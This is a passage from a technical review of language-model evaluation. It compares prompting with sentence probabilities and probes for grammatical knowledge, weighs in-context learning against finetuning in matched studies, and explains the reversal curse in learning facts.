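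Ten of the 19 models gave the same letter in both orders on more than 95% of pairs. Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that prompted accuracy in such models measures a preference for one position and not grammar. This conclusion is too strong, because they average over both orders, so a model that only preferred one letter would score about 50%. Gemma 3 12B chose the same sentence in both orders on only 19% of pairs, yet it scored 84.6% when prompted and 80.1% by probabilities. Its answers mostly follow position, but the underlying probabilities still reflect grammar. Four models chose the same sentence in both orders on more than 60% of pairs, and for three of them the scores from the two methods did not differ significantly.

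### Probing for grammaticality

Sentence probabilities also depend on how common the words are and how plausible the meaning is, so comparing them is a fair test of grammar only when the two sentences match in other respects. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but a model probably assigns it a higher probability than many long, unusual sentences that are grammatical. A probe may be able to separate grammar from these other influences.

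*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes on six language models to tell 50,000 ordinary sentences from copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probes outperformed probabilities on three English grammar benchmarks but did worse than probabilities at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones. A probe that only tracked probability would not show this pattern. Probes trained on English also outperformed probabilities on most tests in six other languages, but probabilities did better on Dutch minimal pairs in all four models tested.

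In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) used a simpler probe whose weights are the average activation for grammatical sentences minus the average for ungrammatical ones. Across 25 models, its accuracy on English minimal pairs ranged from 13.4 points below that of probabilities to 6.9 points above, and it did better relative to probabilities in larger models. Li and Kim always probed the last layer, whereas Wang and colleagues picked the best layer for each model, usually a middle one. This may be part of why the simpler probe did worse.

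Li and Kim also trained their probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to classify improbable sentences as grammatical, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe can also make a model look better than it is. Hewitt and Liang showed this by probing ELMo, a language model from 2018, for part-of-speech tags, which label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Their control task gave each word a random label from the same 45 tags, and the word kept that label wherever it appeared.

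| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 on the random one, so it mostly helps the probe memorize. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a finding about the model. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

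Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. One version adds up code lengths during training, as excess description length does, but in blocks. The first t₁ labels cost log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible tags. A probe trained on those labels sets the code lengths for the next block, then retrains on everything so far before the block after that. The total is

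L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one. A probe that needs a lot of data before it becomes accurate produces a long code, even if its final accuracy is high.

On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The code lengths were much further apart, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. Sending the labels without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. Code length also stayed stable when Voita and Titov changed the probe's size, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to search for settings that made a probe selective.

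*Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the classifier with a trained prompt for the frozen model, and claims that such a prompt learns less of the task by itself than ordinary probes do. Yet the method scored 74.5% on a control task with random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison. The paper questions whether success on control tasks comes from the probe alone, because each random tag is tied to a particular word, and activations usually contain information about which word they came from.

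Voita and Titov's results support this objection. With the same kind of probe, accuracy on random tags was 96.3% on ELMo's input layer, 91.9% on the first layer and 89.4% on the second. Only the activations differed, so selectivity must depend partly on them.

### Whether the model uses the information

To find out whether a model uses the information that a selective probe detects, researchers can remove it and see what changes. With a linear probe, the simplest way is to subtract the part of each activation that lies along the probe's weights w:

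h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Now w·h′ = 0 for every input, so this probe gives them all the same output. Other directions may carry the same information, so removing it thoroughly usually takes several rounds. If the model's predictions barely change afterwards, the model was probably not relying on the property.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced a test of this kind in *Amnesic Probing* and applied it to BERT, a model that predicts missing words. They found that a probe's accuracy in detecting a property was not correlated with how much that property mattered for predicting words. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model uses what the probe detects. The recent grammar findings are also limited in this way, as Li and Kim note that nobody has yet shown a causal link between the boundary their probe finds and the way models represent sentence structure.

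### Model rankings in Holmes

Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) built *Holmes*, a benchmark that uses linear probes to compare 59 language models on 208 datasets about language. Some of its minimal pairs also appear in HELM, a benchmark that prompts models. On these pairs, the two benchmarks' rankings of the models were almost unrelated (Kendall's tau = 0.05). If there were no ties, the rankings agreed on the order of about 52.5% of model pairs.

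Waldis and colleagues take this as evidence that prompting cannot replace probing. But most of the prompted scores were below chance, so the prompted ranking may be largely noise, in which case no other ranking would agree with it. The probe rankings agreed much better with the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models' responses on more general tasks. Tau ranged from about 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the type of linguistic task.

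The benchmark also showed that encoder models, which process a whole sentence at once, did much better under probing than decoder models of similar size, which process it from left to right. On common words such as "the", even a 70-billion-parameter decoder gave less stable results than an encoder with 110 million parameters. A decoder's activation at a word contains nothing about the words that follow, and Waldis and colleagues suggest that this explains the gap. They also note that earlier prompting results had not shown architecture to be so important. The gap may therefore depend more on where the probe reads than on how much grammar decoders have learned.

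### The case for prompting

The linguist Roni Katzir argues that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so a model cannot know a rule and fail to show it. People who misjudge a sentence may correct themselves if they have more time, but Katzir holds that more time does not help a language model. Hu and Levy reply that models may correct such errors when the prompt includes examples or when they write out their reasoning first. This is a good reason to think a single failed prompt does not show the limits of a model's knowledge.

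Pasternak defends prompting differently, comparing it to a test of comprehension and likening sentence probabilities to a test of production. A model processes a sentence in its prompt as input, whereas the sentence's probability measures how likely the model would be to write it. This distinction fits the low agreement that Song and colleagues found.

Researchers can't answer some questions by comparing probabilities. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) examines sentences in which "he" could refer to either of two men. The word "he" has the same probability whichever man it refers to, so researchers have to ask the model which one it refers to.

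*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that prompting scored higher than direct probabilities in nearly all the models it tested on scalar inferences, such as taking "some" to mean "not all". But its accuracy score is the share of "true" responses, so a tendency to answer "true" would also raise it.

Prompting is also closest to how people use these models. A company that wants a chatbot to correct its customers' Ukrainian needs to know whether the chatbot gives the right answer when someone asks. Consistent failure on realistic prompts would be a good reason not to use the chatbot, even if the model had learned the relevant grammar rule in pretraining. Prompting may be the only one of these methods available if the model is closed and its developer does not release token probabilities.

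## Learning a task from examples: in-context learning and finetuning in matched comparisons

When researchers gave in-context learning and finetuning the same models and examples, in-context learning mostly showed no advantage in out-of-distribution generalization. Several studies had concluded by 2023 that it generalizes better, and many researchers suspected that finetuning picks up accidental regularities in the training data, but those studies had compared very different models. Whether finetuning is better or only as good depends on the kind of distribution shift and on how the researcher chooses the finetuned model.

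### Where the belief came from

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) evaluated more than 350 models in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They adapted most of them to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested them on 15 other question sets on topics from film plots to medicine. They measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's score on the other sets exceeds what a fully finetuned model with the same SQuAD score would typically get. Prompted models were more robust by this measure than finetuned ones.

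A model can have high effective robustness without being more accurate out-of-distribution. Suppose finetuned models that score 80 on SQuAD usually score 55 elsewhere, and those that score 92 usually score 62. A prompted model that scores 80 on SQuAD and 62 elsewhere has an effective robustness of 7 points, but it does no better on the other sets than a finetuned model that scores 92 on SQuAD. In the actual results, the finetuned model with the best SQuAD score likewise did about as well out-of-distribution as the best prompted model, and it scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD.

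*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) compared GPT-3 with finetuned versions of two small models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two tests designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. HANS asks whether one sentence follows from another. "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", but a model that only checks for shared words will get this wrong. PAWS asks whether two sentences that share most of their words mean the same thing, such as "How do I convert euros to dollars?" and "How do I convert dollars to euros?"

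| Test | Finetuned BERT | Finetuned RoBERTa | Prompted GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 71.4% | 77.1% | 75.3% |
| PAWS | 40.1% | 39.5% | 73.7% |

On PAWS, GPT-3 may have done little better than always giving the more common answer, which scores about 72% on the version of the dataset that later work used. On HANS, RoBERTa was slightly more accurate than GPT-3, although GPT-3's accuracy fell less from its in-distribution score. According to the survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022), GPT-3 also did much worse on the HANS examples where the shortcut fails than on those where it works.

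These comparisons changed several things at once. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, at least 500 times as many as RoBERTa. Its prompts contained a handful of examples, while BERT and RoBERTa were trained on whole datasets. Awadalla and colleagues gave their prompted models one or four examples and most of their finetuned models all of SQuAD. These results therefore can't show whether the method, the size of the model or the amount of data made the difference.

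### The same models and the same sixteen examples

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, applied finetuning and in-context learning to seven OPT models, which range from 125 million to 30 billion parameters and were pretrained on the same data. In the main experiments, each method used 16 examples, and the researchers repeated every run with ten different sets of examples. Finetuning lasted 40 epochs. The finetuned models answered "Yes" or "No" through their existing output layer rather than a randomly initialized head.

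They used three training sets:

- MNLI and RTE, which ask whether one sentence follows from another. The out-of-distribution test was the part of HANS in which the two sentences share their words.
- QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates. The out-of-distribution test was the version of PAWS built from the same questions.

QQP was uninformative because only 10 of 70 finetuned models did better than always giving the more common answer, and most prompted models also did no better. On the other two datasets, prompting did significantly better out-of-distribution than finetuning only when the prompted model was larger. When the two models were the same size, finetuning did at least as well as prompting.

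Finetuning's lead depended on the checkpoint, meaning the saved copy of the model from a particular point in training. Mosbach and colleagues chose checkpoints either by in-distribution accuracy or by accuracy on HANS itself. This is finetuning's average lead on HANS, in percentage points:

| Model size | RTE, chosen in-distribution | RTE, chosen on HANS | MNLI, chosen in-distribution | MNLI, chosen on HANS |
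|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +11 | +1 | +4 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +15 | +9 | +12 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +14 | +8 | +11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | +6 | 0 | +10 |

Finetuning's large leads at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters are weak evidence about in-context learning at its best, because the prompted models of those sizes scored at or near chance on HANS. In-context learning began to work at 30 billion parameters, averaging 60.5% with RTE examples and 56.7% with MNLI examples. This is the only size at which both methods had clearly learned something. At that size, the methods roughly tie if the researcher chooses the finetuned checkpoint by its in-distribution performance, but finetuning wins by 6 to 10 points if the choice is based on HANS performance.

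Choosing the best of many finetuned checkpoints by their HANS accuracy favors finetuning, because HANS is also the test set. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and show that 50 out-of-distribution examples are enough to identify the good checkpoints. But someone with 16 training examples and 50 labelled examples from the target distribution would probably do better to train on some of the 50, or put them in the prompt, than to use them all to choose a checkpoint.

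The paper concludes that at 30 billion parameters finetuning outperforms in-context learning both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. Its averages don't support this for MNLI, where finetuning scored 6 points lower than in-context learning in-distribution, even with checkpoints chosen for in-distribution accuracy. The averages do support the abstract's more modest claim that the two methods generalize similarly and that finetuned models can generalize well.

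Two further checks supported this weaker conclusion. In the Pythia family, finetuning on RTE scored 0 to 8 points higher on HANS than in-context learning with models of the same size, when the researchers chose checkpoints by in-distribution performance. With OPT, LoRA did about as well as training all the weights. Finetuning with a randomly initialized head did worse overall, as expected from the feature-distortion argument developed for image classifiers, although Mosbach and colleagues did not test that explanation.

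### How much runs vary

Results in these experiments varied widely around their averages. With MNLI examples in the prompt, the 30-billion-parameter model generalized well to HANS in only four of the ten runs, and its best run reached 72.3%, almost 16 points above its average. The runs differed only in which 16 examples the model saw. Finetuned models' results also varied with the choice of examples, and their accuracy on HANS sometimes changed dramatically within a single run, after about 75 training steps.

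Finetuned models with similar in-distribution scores can generalize very differently. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) examined finetuned BERT models that had similar scores on MNLI. Their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on HANS examples where the shortcut fails because the shared words are arranged differently. A comparison based on one finetuned model and one prompt could therefore favour either method by chance.

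### Three conditions for a fair comparison

Ghosh and colleagues argue that earlier studies of in-context learning and finetuning disagree because none met all three conditions for a fair comparison: a precisely defined task, the same data for both methods with each at its own best settings, and a score that means the same thing for both.

The need for a comparable score rules out comparing raw loss, averaged here over the tokens of a string. Suppose a researcher teaches a model an artificial language made of digits, once by finetuning and once in the prompt, and measures the loss on three valid strings and on three near-misses, each with one error:

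| Method | Loss on valid strings | Loss on near-misses | Average on valid strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.60 |
| In-context learning | 0.90, 1.00, 1.10 | 1.05, 1.15, 1.25 | 1.00 |

Judged by raw loss, the finetuned model has learned the language better than the prompted one. But it also assigns more probability to the near-misses, perhaps because it mostly learned to write digits. The prompted model may still assign a third of its probability to tokens that aren't digits, since the list of strings could end and ordinary text could follow. That would add −ln(2/3) ≈ 0.41 per token to the loss of every string, valid or not, which is enough to explain the whole gap between the averages.

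Ghosh and colleagues instead use the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen valid string has a lower loss than a randomly chosen invalid one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has nine possible pairs of a valid string and a near-miss. The valid string has the lower loss in six pairs under finetuning and eight under in-context learning, so the AUCs are 0.67 and 0.89, and the ranking of the two methods reverses. Adding a constant to every loss under one method would not change its AUC.

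The idea resembles minimal pairs, except that the AUC compares every valid string with every invalid one.

Ghosh and colleagues say that Mosbach and colleagues lacked a comparable score. This criticism is only partly fair. Mosbach and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right label was more probable than the wrong one, which also compares two probabilities from the same model with the same prompt. However, a constant preference for "Yes" lowers accuracy but not AUC. So some prompted models that scored 50% on HANS may have distinguished slightly between the two kinds of sentence while giving the same answer to both.

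### Learning artificial grammars

To define the task precisely, Ghosh and colleagues used strings from artificial grammars, which no model could have seen in pretraining. In the main grammar, the smallest units are short runs of digits:

- 3 1 or 1 2 3
- 6 5 or 6 4 5
- 8 7 or 9 8 7

The two versions of each unit are equally likely. Further rules combine one unit of each kind into a group, and then combine groups into longer sequences, again with two equally likely options at each step. For example, 6 5 8 7 3 1 is a valid group, but 6 5 8 7 3 2 is not. Even the shorter strings involve 23 choices, so the probability of any particular string is at most about 1 in 8 million. Memorizing the training strings therefore helps little with new ones.

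Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 models from six families, ranging from 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, with between 1 and 1,024 training strings. They used the same strings for finetuning and in-context learning, with no instructions. For finetuning, they trained all the weights for up to 50 epochs and used the best epoch. For in-context learning, they tried repeating the examples up to 16 times and used the best number of repetitions. They made the near-misses by adding, deleting or replacing one token in a valid string, and checked with a parser that the result was invalid.

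Finetuning did better in-distribution. When finetuned on enough strings, such as 512, every model reached an AUC above 0.99, and larger models had no consistent advantage. In-context learning came close in only a few models, including Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and in most models the gap widened as the number of examples grew. Picking the best of 50 epochs gives finetuning more chances to get a lucky score than picking from five repetition counts, but luck is unlikely to explain why the gap widened with more examples.

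In-context learning also varied much more between models. With up to 32 examples, average AUC ranged from 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families to 0.59 for Llama-3. Model size predicted performance poorly. Qwen-2.5-0.5B scored at least 0.75, while Llama-3.1-8B, with sixteen times as many parameters, scored below 0.6. In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) similarly found that how well prompted models generalized on tests of English sentence structure depended more on pretraining data and later supervision than on size. Models pretrained on code generalized better.

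Ghosh and colleagues also kept the grammar and replaced the digits with letters, or with tokens that models had barely seen in pretraining. In Qwen-2.5-7B, finetuning performance changed little, but in-context learning got considerably worse with the rare tokens. Changing the tokens affected the results more than switching to a different grammar did. Someone who tested only in-context learning might conclude that a model is bad at learning grammars when it struggles with the rare tokens.

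Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, also report that finetuning is less sensitive than prompting to surface form, here the wording of prompts about film reviews. This is weak evidence, because their prompted models, none larger than GPT-2, scored near chance (48.5% to 53.5%) on a two-way choice in the main comparison.

Ghosh and colleagues also correlated the two methods' losses on the same test strings to see whether the same strings were difficult under both. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. The methods seem to learn in similar ways at first and then diverge, so agreement between them with a few examples may not last with more.

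### A tie on grammars and a lead on MNLI

For the out-of-distribution test, Ghosh and colleagues taught each model the original grammar and tested it on five altered versions. The first changes one rule, so that 1 3 2 replaces 1 2 3, and each later version changes one more rule. Finetuning had done better than in-context learning in distribution, but here the two performed almost equally, and both did well only on the version closest to the original.

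The same paper compares the methods on MNLI, where the out-of-distribution test uses sentences from a different genre of text. Finetuning did better than in-context learning both within and across genres. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the contradiction to flaws in natural-language datasets. Qwen-2.5-7B did much better than the other models, so MNLI may have been in its pretraining data. Results within and across genres also did not differ substantially, which suggests that a change of genre is not much of a distribution shift for the models.

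Contamination alone is not a convincing explanation, because both methods start from the same pretrained model and could benefit from its pretraining data. The lack of a difference between genres is more informative, because if changing the genre is hardly a shift, finetuning's in-distribution advantage should carry over, as it did for image classifiers on close replicas of their training sets.

The two tests also change different things. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs that leaves the correct label for each input the same. HANS and PAWS are examples. A change of genre in MNLI is roughly one too, since whether one sentence follows from another doesn't depend on whether they come from a novel or a phone call. Under covariate shift, a model that has learned the task better should usually do better on the test.

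The altered grammars change the rule itself. Every string contains five or eight units of the kind that can be 1 2 3, and each has an even chance of using the altered version. As a result, about 98% of strings from the closest altered grammar are invalid under the original grammar, and a model that learned the original perfectly would correctly assign them low probability. It can still pass the test by detecting the additional error in near-misses, but part of what it learned is now wrong, so it is unsurprising that a finetuned model's better knowledge of the original rules stops helping.

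This explanation is plausible but untested. A test could keep the grammar fixed and change only how often each rule applies, for instance by training on strings that mostly contain 8 7 and testing on strings that mostly contain 9 8 7. If finetuning then did better than in-context learning, the kind of shift would explain the disagreement. If the methods still tied, something about natural language or MNLI would be the likelier cause.

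Ghosh and colleagues describe their MNLI result as consistent with that of Mosbach and colleagues. The two results are broadly similar, but neither replicates the other because the out-of-distribution tests were different. Ghosh and colleagues tested on another genre, which is a mild shift, while Mosbach and colleagues tested on HANS, which is designed to break a shortcut that works on MNLI.

In-context learning also struggles with unfamiliar rules, even though it leaves the weights unchanged. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), small transformers pretrained on some kinds of mathematical function struggled to learn other kinds from examples in the prompt. They behaved as though they were choosing the pretraining function that best fitted the examples. These models were the size of GPT-2 and were trained only on synthetic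 data, so larger language models may be more flexible.

### Whether earlier finetuning baselines were under-trained

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that some studies favoured in-context learning because they stopped finetuning too early. Awadalla and colleagues trained many of their models for two to five epochs. *Deeper Insights Without Updates* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2024) found that in-context learning was better than finetuning at picking up hidden patterns in a task, but it finetuned for only one epoch. On the artificial grammars, the median best epoch was 7.5 for Llama-2, 12 for OPT and 37 for Llama-3, so stopping after one to five epochs would usually have made finetuning look worse than it is.

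But the number of epochs is a poor measure of how much a model has trained, because an epoch on a large dataset contains more weight updates:

| Study | Training examples | Epochs | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosbach and colleagues | 16 | 40 | About 40 |
| Awadalla and colleagues, full SQuAD | About 88,000 | 2 | Over 5,000, if in batches of 32 |

By this count, Mosbach and colleagues trained far less, despite using many more epochs. Yin and colleagues' single epoch could therefore have been enough training or far too little, depending on their dataset and batch sizes.

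Under-training is unlikely to explain the findings of Awadalla and colleagues. They trained some parameter-efficient models for 15 epochs, kept the best checkpoint, and found no noticeable difference in robustness from full finetuning. When they increased the number of examples used to finetune GPT models from 16 to 1,024, effective robustness fell. The difference in model size and the choice of measure probably matter more.

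In some comparisons that favoured in-context learning, the finetuned model was trained for much longer. Bertsch et al. (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, compared finetuning with prompts containing hundreds or thousands of examples. *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (2025), which follows their setup, trains a rank-8 LoRA for 30 epochs. Ghosh and colleagues suggest a different reason for in-context learning's success in such cases: finetuning makes the model forget some of its general knowledge of language.

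### What counts as the same data

Finetuning and in-context learning may not both perform at their best when given the same examples. Finetuning can usually use every example in a dataset, but a prompt may work better with fewer. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 76% with 256 examples in the prompt to 73% with 512. On another task, Qwen2.5-7B performed best with 256 examples and gradually declined as more were added. A researcher who uses 1,024 examples for both methods could therefore be testing in-context learning with too many.

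A prompt can also contain different examples for each test question. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026) found that, for translation into languages with little training data, 50 examples chosen by their similarity to the sentence being translated worked as well on average as 250 random ones, and 250 similar examples matched 1,000 random ones. This fits Bertsch et al.'s conclusion that most of the benefit of very long prompts comes from looking back at similar examples rather than from learning the task. Ghosh and colleagues chose their examples at random, which makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out one of in-context learning's practical advantages.

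The translation study also combined the methods. The researchers finetuned Gemma 3 27B with LoRA on a pool of 1,012 sentences, then put sentences from the same pool in the prompt. This further improved translation into Efik, a Nigerian language, so finetuning alone had evidently not given the model all the benefit it could get from the examples.

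## Learning new facts: documents in the prompt and documents in the training data

Finetuning usually generalizes about as well as in-context learning when models learn a task from solved examples. But when models learn new facts from documents, they are usually much better at inferring what the facts imply if the documents are in the prompt than if the models were finetuned on them. The best-known case is the reversal curse, in which a model finetuned on "A is B" cannot answer questions that require "B is A", although it answers them easily when "A is B" is in its prompt.

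### The reversal curse

To be sure that pretraining could not have supplied the answers, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, used invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They wrote 30 facts with the name first, 30 with the description first, and 30 in both orders, in separate documents, to teach the model that such facts are reversible. With 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order, this made 3,600 documents. They finetuned GPT-3 on all of them and tested it with new wordings:

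| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

In 12 finetuning runs on four sizes of GPT-3, the correct name was never significantly more probable than a random one. Sentence probabilities therefore revealed no knowledge here, although for grammar they often revealed knowledge that a model's answers did not.

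Berglund and colleagues then tested GPT-3 models that they had not finetuned on the facts. Each prompt contained one fact and three solved examples of reversal. Accuracy was 97% to 100% at every model size, down to 350 million parameters. The test is easy because the model only has to copy part of the one relevant sentence in the prompt.

Changing the finetuning method did not help. Full finetuning of Llama-7B failed. Prompt tuning, which trains only a few added input vectors, also failed, although it was tested on only one fact. The problem may also affect facts learned in pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

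### Whole datasets in the prompt

A fairer comparison gives both methods the same documents. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues finetuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on several invented datasets. They also put each dataset in the prompt of the model without finetuning it. They measured the probability the model gave each possible answer, without listing the options in the prompt.

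| What the test requires | Example | Advantage of in-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a fact about a celebrity | Naming the director of "A Journey Through Time" | Nearly perfect, against nearly zero |
| Reversing a nonsense comparison | Femp are more dangerous than glon, so glon are less dangerous than femp | Smaller but noticeable |
| Completing a syllogism | All glon are yomp and all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp | Large |
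| Reversals and syllogisms within a larger body of knowledge | Gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, so gruds are rony | Substantial |
| Inferences about a category from its parent category alone | The model reads only that gruds are abmes, and must infer the rest | Minimal |

The last two rows use a dataset of 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects. Lampinen and colleagues took its structure from the real world but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. "Gruds are abmes", for example, stands for "dogs are mammals".

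The finetuned model scored nearly zero on celebrities, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because it favoured names it had practised producing in training, whatever the question. This bias alone could hide a weak ability to reverse facts. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) removed this bias by also training Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce every name at random, without a description. Plain finetuning still failed, even with 16 attempts per question, so the bias does not explain the reversal curse.

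The data were not perfectly matched either. For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because long prompts made the model less accurate. Many documents repeated the same facts, but if the mismatch favoured either method, it was probably finetuning.

The advantage of in-context learning over finetuning also depends on the model and the words used. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, in-context accuracy fell considerably. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse in context than after finetuning on some tests, including syllogisms. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini models, but *New News* (Park, 2025) also found a substantial advantage for in-context learning, using Qwen 2.5 models and invented news stories.

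Finetuning did score above chance on reversals in the larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model could reach the answer indirectly, through other facts. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may never learn the reverse directly, but if it also learns that eagles have wings, it can associate eagles with birds through wings. The reversal curse is therefore most severe for isolated facts, which are the kind researchers tend to invent for experiments.

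### Why a weight update works in one direction

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, explain the asymmetry with a model that predicts the next token from a single token. In its simplest version, all the weights are in one table, Θ. The entry Θᵢⱼ is the score for token j when the input is token i, and a softmax turns the scores in row i into probabilities. Training on the pair "i, then j" changes the scores in row i by a multiple of

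- 1 − p(j|i) for the correct token j
- −p(k|i) for every other token k

and leaves all other rows alone. The reverse question uses row j, which has not changed.

Suppose there are four tokens, including "Daphne" and "director", and every score starts at zero, so each token has a probability of 0.25. One training step on "Daphne, then director", with a learning rate of 1, raises the score for "director" in the row for "Daphne" to 0.75 and lowers the other three to −0.25. The probability of "director" after "Daphne" rises to 0.48, and more steps bring it close to 1. But the row for "director" still contains only zeros, so the probability of "Daphne" after "director" stays at 0.25.

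Tokens in a real model share weights, so training on one direction could affect the other. Zhu and colleagues prove that with high-dimensional random embeddings the effect is negligible, even if the model trains on other pairs in both directions. In experiments with multi-layer transformers, they find only a weak correlation between the two directions.

In-context learning avoids the problem because the model doesn't need to store the fact. The question comes after the whole statement, and attention lets each token draw on any token before it, so the order within the statement matters little. If the question mentions "A Journey Through Time", attention can find those words in the statement and retrieve the name beside them, and if it mentions Daphne Barrington, attention can find her name and retrieve the description.

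On this account, the reversal curse comes from the training objective, which only rewards predicting later words from earlier ones, and from data that give each fact in one order. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute it more to the transformer architecture. They conjecture that transformers represent the same concept inconsistently and mix up different concepts. Their alternative design, built on an architecture that learns to predict representations rather than tokens, reversed facts without reversed training data. But this design changes the objective as well as the architecture, so its success doesn't show which of the two caused the curse.

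### Facts that are stored but hard to retrieve

A finetuned model's score on reversals also depends on how researchers ask the question. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) finetuned six chat models on the same kind of celebrity facts and tested them with open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The table gives the range across models. Scores on open questions measure how many of the answer's words appear in the response.

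| Order in training | Question | Open | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name to description | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Description to name | 0.3–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Name to description | 5–11% | 24–28% |
| Description first | Description to name | 85–94% | 22–31% |

After name-first training, models that almost never produced the right name could usually pick it from a list, probably because the list supplies the names and the models had learned to recall descriptions from names. When Lin and colleagues prompted four of the models to state a relevant fact before choosing, most of the facts began with a name. This tendency to start from names also explains why, in the last row, models that could answer an open question scored at chance when given the options. They had learned to recall these facts only from descriptions.

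The models might have picked the right option just because the name and description had appeared together in training. Lin and colleagues point out that relying on that association would have worked equally well for description-first facts.

Lampinen and colleagues also used four possible names but did not show them to the model, and the finetuned model scored nearly zero. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that showing the names accounts for most of the difference in scores. Larger models behave similarly on real facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones, except in multiple-choice form.

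A model can fail to retrieve a fact it has learned even when the question doesn't reverse the order of the fact. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, on invented countries and their capitals. They trained one copy on a first set of facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B," and the other on the same facts written in five forms, including questions and commands. They then trained both copies identically on a second set of facts, all written as statements.

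| Prompt for a fact in the second set | Statements only at first | Five forms at first |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Neither copy had seen the last two prompts in training. Four times as much training on the second set left the score at 0.0%, and the contrast also appeared with LoRA. Jang and colleagues could even teach retrieval with false facts. When the first set paired each country with the wrong capital, the score on the list-style prompt still rose to 64%. The way of asking carried over, so this failure comes from the training data. It carried over much less well to a form that shared no two-token sequence with the training forms (third row).

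Models also struggle to combine two facts they have learned. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught six models pairs of facts, such as which gene the embryo expresses and which drug targets that gene. The models recalled 97% to almost 100% of the facts, but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that needed both. Models memorized the facts faster with full finetuning than with LoRA, but full finetuning did not consistently make them better at using the facts.

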